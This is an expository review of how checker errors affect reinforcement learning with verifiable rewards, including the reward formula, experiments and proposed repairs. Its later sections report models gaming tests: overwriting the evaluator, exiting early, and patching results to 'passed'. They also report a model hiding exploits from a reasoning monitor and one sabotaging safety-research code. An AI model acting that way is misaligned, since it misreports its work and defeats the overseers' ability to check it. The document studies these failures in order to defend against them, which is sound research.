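In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker's mistake can affect every answer the model gives afterwards. Findings on how serious this is vary widely. Some researchers have trained a model successfully with 40% of the rewards reversed, while others have ruined one with a flaw that at first affected only a small share of its answers.

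### One step of training

A common method for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage leads to a stronger adjustment.

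Suppose the model gives eight answers, two of them correct. The checker accepts both correct answers and one of the six wrong ones. Three answers have a reward of 1, so the group average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The table compares the advantages with those from a checker that makes no mistakes.

| Answers | Advantage with a perfect checker | Advantage with one false positive |
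|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| 1 wrong but accepted | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| 5 wrong and rejected | −0.58 | −0.77 |

Training reinforces a wrong answer that the checker accepts as much as a correct one, and it reinforces the correct answers less than it should. If the checker accepts all eight answers to a question or rejects them all, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

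### Random errors and the factor J

Over many questions, random errors have a simple average effect. Suppose the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, whatever the answer looks like. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. If the model is right with probability c, its expected reward is

c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a = a + Jc, where J = 1 − a − b

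Subtracting this average shows how far each kind of answer stands above or below it:

correct answer: (1 − b) − (a + Jc) = J(1 − c)

wrong answer: a − (a + Jc) = −Jc

With a perfect checker, J is 1 and the two values are 1 − c and −c. Random errors therefore multiply the whole learning signal by J.

For example, if a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of correct ones (b = 0.2), then J = 0.7. A model that is right a quarter of the time has an expected reward of 0.275. On average, correct answers score 0.525 above this and wrong answers score 0.175 below it. With a perfect checker, these gaps would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the errors shrink both to 70% of their full size. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which lowers the 70% to 68% in this example but doesn't change the direction of learning.

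If J = 0, the checker accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones, and training has no consistent direction. If J is below 0, the checker accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, and training makes the model worse. Corrections such as *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) build on this formula and assume that errors are random and J is positive.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out these dynamics for GRPO and tested them on Python programming problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model and reversed the test results at random, at rates they chose. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

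| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. The results support the prediction about direction, but they don't show that the noisy runs would have caught up, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with the runs still at different levels. J alone also doesn't determine how much harm errors do, since at J = 0.3 false positives did more harm than false negatives.

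### Training on reversed rewards

The best-known evidence that training tolerates errors comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed every reward for a random share of them, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. With 40% of questions reversed, J averages 0.2, yet the model still improved from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were right. At 50%, where J is 0, training failed.

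Lv and colleagues suggest that the model coped because many wrong answers contain sound reasoning worth encouraging. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using stock phrases such as "we know that". It reached 70.21% before its answers became so long that they hit the length limit without a conclusion. The result suggests that Qwen could already do much of the mathematics and that training mainly got it to reason at length.

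Other models are less tolerant of faulty rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiments when 30% of rewards were reversed. J is 0.4 at that error rate, so the formula predicts slower learning but no collapse. Llama had also done worse than Qwen with correct rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that tolerance depends on how well a model already suits the task. Qwen held up under faulty rewards in mathematics, where it was strong, but neither Qwen nor Llama gained anything from them on hard logic puzzles.

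How the errors are distributed may also matter. Lv and colleagues argue that reversing individual rewards does little harm, which is why they reversed whole questions. Gupta and Joshi cite the opposite result from Andreas Plesner and colleagues, who trained models to write code. Their best result stayed within 2 points of the clean run when they reversed up to 15% of whole groups, but reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

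Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the general claim that such training tolerates errors. They found that at least 16% of the answer keys were correct in a dataset that earlier researchers had treated as entirely wrong. They removed the correct keys and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct keys. Across several benchmarks, the loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

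These keys were wrong answers that the same model had given earlier, not random ones, so they rewarded mistakes it already tended to make. This largely explains the disagreement with Lv and colleagues, as Gupta and Joshi also point out. These keys keep pushing the model in the same direction, while random reversals encourage wrong answers on one question and right ones on the next.

Human errors can also harm training. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 62% of 600 examples from a popular dataset for translating questions into database queries. Across five models, training on the uncorrected examples gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

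### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The formula for J assumes that a and b stay fixed. If the checker wrongly accepts any answer with a certain feature, the model can learn to produce that feature, and a rises during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by building flaws into an exact checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models got about 20% right at the start.

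With the exact checker, Qwen's accuracy rose to 85.6%. When the checker also accepted every answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model had learned to write something resembling a Python program and make up the program's output. When the word was "Certainly" instead, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model started its answers with the word but still did most of the sums correctly.

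The error rate before training would not have predicted either result. If 5% of wrong answers contain the trigger at first, then a = 0.05 and J = 0.95, which suggests that training will go almost normally. But an answer with the trigger always earns 1, while an answer without it earns 1 only if the sum is right, which at first happens about a fifth of the time. Training therefore makes the trigger more common. Once every answer contains it, they all earn 1, J is 0 and learning stops. The model's accuracy then depends on what it learned along with the trigger, which was ordinary arithmetic for "Certainly" and fake program output for "python".

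Egashira and colleagues measured this link with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that an exact checker would give to answers containing the trigger. It is positive if those answers are better than average. They then trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, four of which show the pattern.

| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
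|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The trigger "Reason step by", which comes from the instructions in the question, appeared in about 13% of answers and ruined the model. It ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about equally unhelpful but appeared in only about 6% of answers, and the model stopped using it before it could dominate its answers. These results don't establish an exact threshold, because the phrases differ in other ways and the researchers tested only phrases found in 5% to 15% of answers. A trigger that never occurs has no effect. For example, a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote the trigger "python", and it learned as if the checker had no flaw.

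The trigger also has to work reliably for models to exploit it. When the checker accepted answers with "python" only half of the time, the models did not exploit the flaw, and it only slightly delayed training. This may be because their accuracy on ordinary answers soon passed 50%, after which doing the sum earned more reward than using the trigger. When the checker accepted the trigger 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but partly recovered after about 100 steps.

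A checker with fewer errors can do more harm. In another test, the checker accepted answers close to the right one, and the models' accuracy levelled off. The researchers then halved the accepted range so that it covered only answers that were too high, or only those that were too low. Fewer wrong answers qualified, but the models did worse, probably because all the errors now pushed them in the same direction.

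Systematic false negatives did much less damage. The most extreme checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then learned arithmetic, but later than usual. False positives are more harmful because they reward a model even when it stops doing the task, whereas a model can work around false negatives and still do it.

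Egashira and colleagues found the same patterns when they repeated the main runs with three random seeds and when they used a larger, 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The task was simple and the flaws were artificial, so the experiments show what can happen and why, but not how often real checkers cause it.

### How often real checkers err

Answer matchers, which compare a final answer with a key, mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used matchers on maths problems. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. That share rose to 22% on a harder set of problems, and one matcher rejected 53% of correct answers to general science questions. A matcher may fail to treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as equal, or 0.5π and 90° as the same angle.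 The matchers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, so this problem can grow as models improve.

A checker's settings matter as much as its type. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by E. Xin of four configurations of common matchers. One configuration accepted 53.8% of a set of rewritten but mathematically identical answers, and another accepted 95.2% of the same set. Xin also found that one matcher accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, a false positive that a model could exploit.

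Unit tests usually err the other way, by accepting wrong programs, as GenProg's did. According to Gupta and Joshi, C. Zhang found that the original tests for a set of short Python tasks accepted 15.3% of the programs that a fuller set of tests rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong. Tests written by a language model can instead reject correct programs. In an audit by Shreshth Rajan, 61.9% of such tests for software repairs were defective and rejected the official fix.

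Language-model judges tend to accept too many answers. Xin-Qiang Cai and colleagues compared a judge with an answer matcher on MATH-500, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* measured the error rates of AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores answers numerically. The table gives J, calculated from the error rates that Gupta and Joshi report from both papers.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J |
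|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The AceMath figures come from different test data, so they can't be compared directly with the other two, but they show that not every model-based checker is too lenient.

If its errors are random, a judge with a J of 0.50 should only slow training, but judges' errors often aren't random. Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that some judges approve an answer consisting of a single colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought Process:". On average, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted 80.6% of answers of this kind, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. In one training run against a vulnerable judge, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Tung-Ling Li and colleagues in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly because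 the models had learned to submit empty answers.

A judge that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers can still be exploited by a model trained on its verdicts. Huang and colleagues trained a model to check answers, and it became a more accurate judge than the original. But another model trained on its verdicts learned to exploit its flaws and ended with an average score of 55.6, compared with 57.3 when the original model was the judge.

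If a model can edit the checker, it may learn to tamper with it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by R. Wu and R. Tang in which Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It ended up doing so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues found that models can learn such exploits from examples. They first trained six models on a set of solutions, only 1.2% of which contained exploits, and two of the six began exploiting the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Without this initial training, two of eight models learned to do so.

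Yet some real flaws do little harm. C. Zhang trained a model for 800 steps on the weak Python tests and found that the tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. The model's accuracy on separate problems barely changed, and the share of rewards going to wrong programs did not grow. The gaps in the tests differed from task to task, and the model apparently found no general way to exploit them.

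In all of these rates, "correct" means that the final answer is right. If the goal is sound reasoning, a checker that tests only the answer has a specification error. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Anthropic's Claude judged the reasoning to be flawed in 26.28% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *Cliff* (2026), a language model that read the whole solution agreed with the answer checker 85% to 90% of the time. Both figures are rough because they depend on a language model's opinion of the reasoning.

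### Seven faulty checkers compared with an exact one

Researchers usually have to measure a real checker's errors with another imperfect test or a human judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a task where a computer can work out the right explanation exactly. In the task, rules allow or block an AI agent's request to use a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and there are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every minimal set of features that is enough to settle the decision on any request.

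A model with 4 billion parameters had to state the decision and name the features responsible for it. Apart from penalties for wrong decisions and excessive length, the exact score was

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the named features that are necessary, and recall is the share of the necessary features that the model named. If three features are necessary for the decision and the model names those three along with five others, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and the score is 0.55.

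The researchers trained copies of the model for 150 steps with different checkers, including seven kinds of faulty ones, while the exact checker scored every output in the background. The table shows the exact checker's score on rules the model had not seen in training, which was 0.73 before training. Where an entry has two numbers, they come from two separate runs.

| Checker used in training | Final exact score |
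|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Uses old rules, with one rule missing | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language model identifies the features named | 0.87 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.82 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.71 |
| Measures only recall | 0.69 |
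| Checks only that the named features are sufficient | 0.67, 0.64 |

The recall and sufficiency checkers did not penalize irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations. With the sufficiency checker, the model went from naming an average of 6.0 features to 7.5 in one run, and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. In the first run, that checker gave the explanations a score of 0.94 on the unseen rules, while their exact score was 0.67.

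The checker that scored only decisions failed differently. The model already got nearly every decision right, so all the answers in a group earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Random misreading did more harm than the theory of J suggests. At a rate of 15% per feature, the model finished below its starting score, so the errors did more than slow its learning. With ten features, though, that rate means about 80% of explanations contain at least one misreading, and the checker gives a graded score instead of accepting or rejecting. The tolerance found for reversed yes-or-no rewards therefore doesn't necessarily extend to graded scores.

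The harmless checkers often misjudged how good an explanation was but usually ranked the better of two explanations higher. GRPO compares answers within a group, so the ranking of the scores matters more than their level. The language model that identified the features scored explanations too high at the start, giving an average of 0.88 when the exact score was 0.73, but it ranked the worse of two explanations higher only 9% of the time. The sufficiency checker did so 21% of the time, and the checker based only on decisions ranked explanations no better than chance.

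Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated the experiment with different software, hardware and models. The sufficiency checker lowered the final score in all ten new runs, and the drop was statistically clear in seven. But the loss was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and they could not find out why it was smaller. The study is good evidence that checkers that overrate padded answers do harm, but it doesn't show how much harm to expect elsewhere. It also covers only small models and one unusual kind of task.

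### Whether training finds new solutions

Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR with a good checker lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the trained model should do better on a single attempt, but the original model should catch up when both get many attempts.

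One argument that GRPO doesn't teach a model new solutions is that it can reward only what the model produces. If a model finds the solution to a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains it 0.08% of the time. In all other groups, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing. In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, a solution that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, and the correct solution that was most common at the start crowds out the other correct ones. This could reduce the number of problems a trained model can solve in many attempts. Rad and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yang Yue and colleagues that reported such a loss. Lv and colleagues make a similar argument based on their experiment with stock phrases, in which the model improved without any information about which answers were right.

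The mathematical argument is weaker than it seems. A language model gives almost any text some small probability, so in practice a solution is rare rather than impossible. The analysis also treats each question separately, but practice on easier questions may make the model more likely to solve a harder one.

Several experiments do show gains when models get many attempts. Zhu and Kang found that a model trained on correct answer keys beat the original at every number of attempts tested. The model trained on wrong keys beat the original only on a single attempt and did up to 6.1% worse with more. Some of the reported loss of range may therefore come from faulty rewards rather than from RLVR itself. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B surpassed the original model's best of 16 attempts after training on newly generated arithmetic problems.

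The experiments by Egashira and colleagues gave mixed results. They tested the original models at two settings of temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are. The table shows accuracy on the sums before and after training with the exact checker.

| Model and number of attempts | Original, temperature 1 | Original, temperature 0.6 | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1 attempt | 20.6% | 53.3% | 85.6% |
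| Qwen, 16 attempts | 86.2% | 93.8% | 91.0% |
| OLMo, 1 attempt | 16.2% | 28.3% | 93.5% |
| OLMo, 16 attempts | 75.8% | 81.0% | 96.2% |

OLMo solved more problems after training, whether the original model was sampled at temperature 1 or 0.6. Training seems to have extended Qwen's range relative to the original model at 1 but slightly reduced it relative to the original at 0.6, so a comparison that uses only one temperature can be misleading.

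Benchmark scores can also mislead when a model may have seen the problems before. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen many of the problems in training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama could complete 3.8%. On the new arithmetic problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, only correct rewards produced clear and stable gains. The cause is still disputed, but a rise on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a Qwen model has learned anything new. This weakens the evidence from stock phrases and from much other work, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a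 Qwen model.

The positive results are also limited because they rely on only 16 attempts. If the original model finds a solution once in 1,000 attempts, 16 attempts have a 98% chance of missing it. A gain measured over 16 attempts therefore can't show whether training produced a new solution or made a very rare one common.

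## Making checkers hold up during training, 2025 to 2026

Most repairs for faulty checkers address one kind of error, and researchers have usually tested them only against that kind. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. In several of the tests described below, the researchers built the flaw into the checker themselves. This makes the repair's effect easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the repair would work on a flaw nobody has noticed.

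### Correcting for known error rates

If a checker errs at random and its error rates are known, a formula can undo the errors on average. With a for the share of wrong answers it accepts and b for the share of correct answers it rejects, the formula is

corrected reward = (reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. An accepted answer then earns 0.9 / 0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one earns −0.1 / 0.7, or −0.14. Correct answers earn 1 on average and wrong ones earn 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

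The correction makes individual rewards vary more. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, each verdict becomes a reward of either +5 or −5, and training needs many more samples to average out the errors. Researchers apply the correction after GRPO compares each answer with its group, because that comparison would cancel a correction made to the raw rewards.

Xin-Qiang Cai and colleagues tested a version that needs only b. Gupta and Joshi report that this version can estimate b during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small language model. With artificial errors that depended on an answer's format, the trained model scored 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimated error rates from labelled examples and raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points.

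The correction fails when errors follow a pattern. Zhu and Kang tried it on answer keys made from the model's own mistakes, and it did not help even when they supplied the true error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either method against a flaw that a model can learn to exploit. There is little reason to expect success, because the formula assumes that *a* stays fixed, and a model that learns a trigger raises *a*.

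### Better answer matching and sturdier judges

Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so the usual fix is to recheck the answers they reject. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecks only the answers a matcher has rejected. It raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Huang and colleagues similarly combined a matcher with a model, which raised scores by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%. Both groups worked with naturally occurring errors. Rechecking can also let in wrong answers, and the TinyV paper does not report how often it does.

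A more accurate checker does not always train a much better model. xVerify is far more accurate than the widely used matcher Math-Verify on a fixed set of answers, but using it for rewards added only 0.8 points. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 checkers for robots, lists three ways to validate a checker: its agreement with human labels, the performance of a model trained on it, and its behaviour when a model tries to exploit it. xVerify did much better than Math-Verify on the first but only slightly better on the second.

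Judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict seem easier to exploit than classifiers, which give a verdict directly. In tests by Huang and colleagues, simple patterns fooled reasoning judges in up to 77.9% of cases, while the classifiers withstood them. In training, a model exploited their fine-tuned reasoning judge, and the model's reward diverged from its true score at around step 450, which did not happen with the classifier. One possible reason is that text in an answer can steer the reasoning a judge then writes.

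A checker that gives a direct score can still be exploited. Process reward models score each step of a solution, and Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training against one cut a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 71.1% to 31.2%. The researchers avoided the exploit by consulting the process reward model only when every answer in a group was wrong.

Another option is to retrain a judge on strings known to fool it. Tung-Ling Li and colleagues did this after seeing models collapse into submitting empty answers. Retraining cut the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses they had seen across two datasets recurred. But another search soon found new strings that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

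### Tests that make the shortcut fail

Unit tests sometimes accept wrong programs, and extra tests can close these gaps. C. Zhang found that inspecting 16 sampled programs per task was enough to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives. The gaps had barely affected the trained model's accuracy, so the repair made the reward more accurate but would not necessarily improve the model. Shreshth Rajan's automatic procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for only $3.60. Hiding the tests prevents a model from copying the expected answers, but the model still learns from the verdicts during training, so it can find gaps by trial and error.

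A better-designed test can block a whole class of shortcuts. Lukas Helff and colleagues gave models puzzles that required inferring a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tested only whether an answer gave each example the right label, so models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule. One model did so on up to 74% of hard puzzles. The researchers fixed this by testing the same answer on an equivalent puzzle with the objects renamed, where a genuine rule still works but a list of labels fails. According to Gupta and Joshi, this kept the gap between reward and true performance close to zero. However, the researchers had to understand the shortcut before they could design the test.

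*Gaia2* also describes fixing its checker after an agent exploited it. The checker compares an agent's actions with reference actions, requiring an exact match for details such as which email the agent answered and using an AI judge for free text. When a question called for the contact with the most calendar events, the agent replied with a long tangle of template code that never gave a name, and the judge accepted it. The fix was to check the style of the agent's messages in every task. The paper reports that this stopped the exploit but gives no rates from before or after.

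On 450 human-labelled runs, the Gaia2 checker matched the human labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it accepted were successes. An AI judge given all the criteria at once matched the labels 72% of the time, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were successes. The runs came from agents attempting the benchmark, so these figures don't measure how reliable the checker would be when a model is trained to satisfy it.

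### Checkers kept out of training

A held-out checker scores a model's outputs but never supplies the reward, so training does not push the model to exploit it. If the reward rises while the held-out score does not, the model may be exploiting the checker that supplies the reward. Anas Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions, using a weak AI judge to mark each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. A panel of stronger models then checked the marks. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%.

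There was no such trend with a strong judge, but judges that did not use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions. The panel could expose the weak judge's mistakes, but because it applied the same rubric, finding what the rubric left out required judges that did not use it.

A held-out checker can also miss the same flaws as the judge used in training. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, models trained against reasoning judges produced text that also got undeservedly high scores from the held-out judge used as the standard. One model reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark with such text.

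Egashira and colleagues tried replacing a flawed checker with an exact one for some training steps. When they used the exact checker at every tenth step, flaws that had made accuracy level off only delayed learning. Preventing a collapse required the exact checker at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. These flaws were artificial, and checking sums exactly takes almost no resources, whereas exact checking takes a lot for most tasks. Wan and colleagues found that robot checkers become less credible as their verdicts take fewer resources and come earlier and more often.

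### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when a model earns more reward while giving fewer correct answers. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts, and q the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, then

share of correct answers = p × (1 − q)

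Training raises p. The share of correct answers falls if q rises fast enough to outweigh this:

p × (increase in q) > (1 − q) × (increase in p)

For example, suppose p is 0.6 and q is 0.3, and a short stretch of training raises p by 0.01 and q by 0.02. The rise in q lowers the share of correct answers by 0.6 × 0.02, or 0.012, and the rise in p raises it by only 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.007. The share therefore falls by about half a percentage point while the reward goes up.

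Whether q rises depends partly on which accepted answers are already common. In the simplest case, a model has three possible outputs: a correct one, a wrong one that the checker accepts, and one that it rejects. Training strengthens each accepted output in proportion to how often the model already produces it, so the wrong one gains relative to the correct one if it starts out more common. In a larger model, the outputs share parameters, so a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones may also shift the balance between correct answers and accepted wrong ones, in either direction.

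Both effects appeared in small simulations in which the checker accepted two thirds of outputs at the start. When 10% of the accepted outputs were wrong, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the record of such training cannot, in general, reveal the accepted errors. A task could have two versions, one in which every answer the checker accepts is correct and one in which some accepted answers are wrong. If the checker gives the same verdicts in both, then with the same random choices the model gives the same answers, earns the same rewards and undergoes the same updates. A monitor that sees only this record must reach the same conclusion about both versions, so it must be wrong about one of them.

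A similar argument applies to reducing the errors. In two versions of a task, the accepted answers that are correct in one can be wrong in the other, and vice versa, so any change that reduces errors in one version reduces correct answers in the other. So no method that relies only on the record can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. This includes the common precaution of limiting how much training can change the model.

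The proof rules out a guarantee for every possible task, but detection may still be possible in practice because people have information beyond the checker's verdicts. For example, they may know that a single colon cannot answer a mathematics question.

### Auditing a sample of accepted answers

An audit supplies the missing information by establishing whether an accepted answer is really correct. It can work even if most answers go unaudited. Suppose researchers audit a random quarter of the accepted answers. Each accepted answer counts as 1, but each error they find counts as 1 − 4, or −3, because it stands for four errors. Wrong answers that the checker accepts then average

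0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0

while correct ones still earn 1.

Moya and colleagues apply this idea to the training step. They estimate which change to the model's parameters would make the errors more common, then adjust the parameters in the opposite direction. A refined version, called projected audit correction, first removes the part of this adjustment that would alter the overall acceptance rate, so correct answers increase by as much as errors decrease.

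The guarantee that errors will fall and correct answers rise assumes that the checker stays the same and never rejects a correct answer. It also assumes that training follows the exact average direction, with no sampling noise. The audits must be accurate and cover every error that the model produces and the checker accepts, and the correction must be strong enough to overcome the checker's push towards errors.

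The researchers relaxed some of these assumptions in an experiment with Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules and write out the 12-digit result. The faulty checker checked only the last two digits. Every question included a hint with the right final pair but a mistake earlier on, so the model could pass by copying the hint. The model first learned from examples of correct, copied and rejected answers, and each training run then sampled 320 answers. The table shows average results from five runs, measured on separate questions.

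| Training | Accepted answers audited | Accepted by checker | Correct | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With projected correction | Half | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| With projected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
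| With simple correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. The simple correction ended about as well as the projected one, which mainly made learning faster. With full auditing, 85.0% of answers were correct after 5 of the 20 rounds using the projected correction, compared with 65.6% using the simple one.

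The results for partial audits are the useful ones, since anyone who audits every accepted answer no longer needs the faulty checker. But they come from one artificial flaw that was already common when training began. If an exploit appears in only one accepted answer in 1,000, a random sample of 72 has a 93% chance of missing it. The audits were also done by a program that knew the right answer. If mathematicians audited written proofs instead, each verdict could take hours and some would be wrong.

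### Penalties on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often describe exploits openly in it. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, describes using GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a more advanced model during training on coding tasks. This monitor detected exploits much better than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. Lowering the reward whenever the reasoning mentions an exploit makes the monitor part of the checker, and the model can then satisfy it by leaving the exploit out of its reasoning.

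Google measured this effect in a small training run where the model's written reasoning could affect its reward. The run did not contribute to any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with exploits became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with exploits became 26% more common. The share of exploits that the model's reasoning left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

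If the number of exploits also grew by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled and the openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. Anyone judging the run by the model's vocabulary would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of exploits stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. The evidence comes from only two runs.

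R. Wu and R. Tang penalised a model's internal activity instead of its words. They identified a pattern of activity associated with shortcuts in the Phi-4-mini model that had learned to overwrite its evaluator, and gave less credit to attempts that matched the pattern strongly. Gupta and Joshi report that tampering fell from 99.9% of attempts to 24.9% and that the share of problems solved rose to 12.0%. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested it on only one exploit. A model might also learn to avoid the pattern while still tampering, as Google's model learned to avoid the words.

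### Exploits that spread to other behaviour

A model that learns to exploit a checker may also start to misbehave in unrelated situations, as Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025. They trained a model on invented documents that described ways to cheat coding tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up study, lists the three exploits that the tasks allowed. A program could exit before any test could fail, return an object that counted as equal to everything, or add a file that changed the test results to "passed".

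Once exploits succeeded in more than 2% of attempts, misbehaviour increased on all six of the Anthropic team's evaluations. In one evaluation, the model worked on code for safety research and tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

The team then added a line to the training instructions telling the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still exploited them in more than 99% of attempts, but its misbehaviour elsewhere was 75% to 90% lower. This is probably because a model allowed to exploit a test does not learn to associate exploiting it with breaking rules. The added line limits the damage from a faulty checker but does not repair it, since the model still learns the exploit instead of the task.

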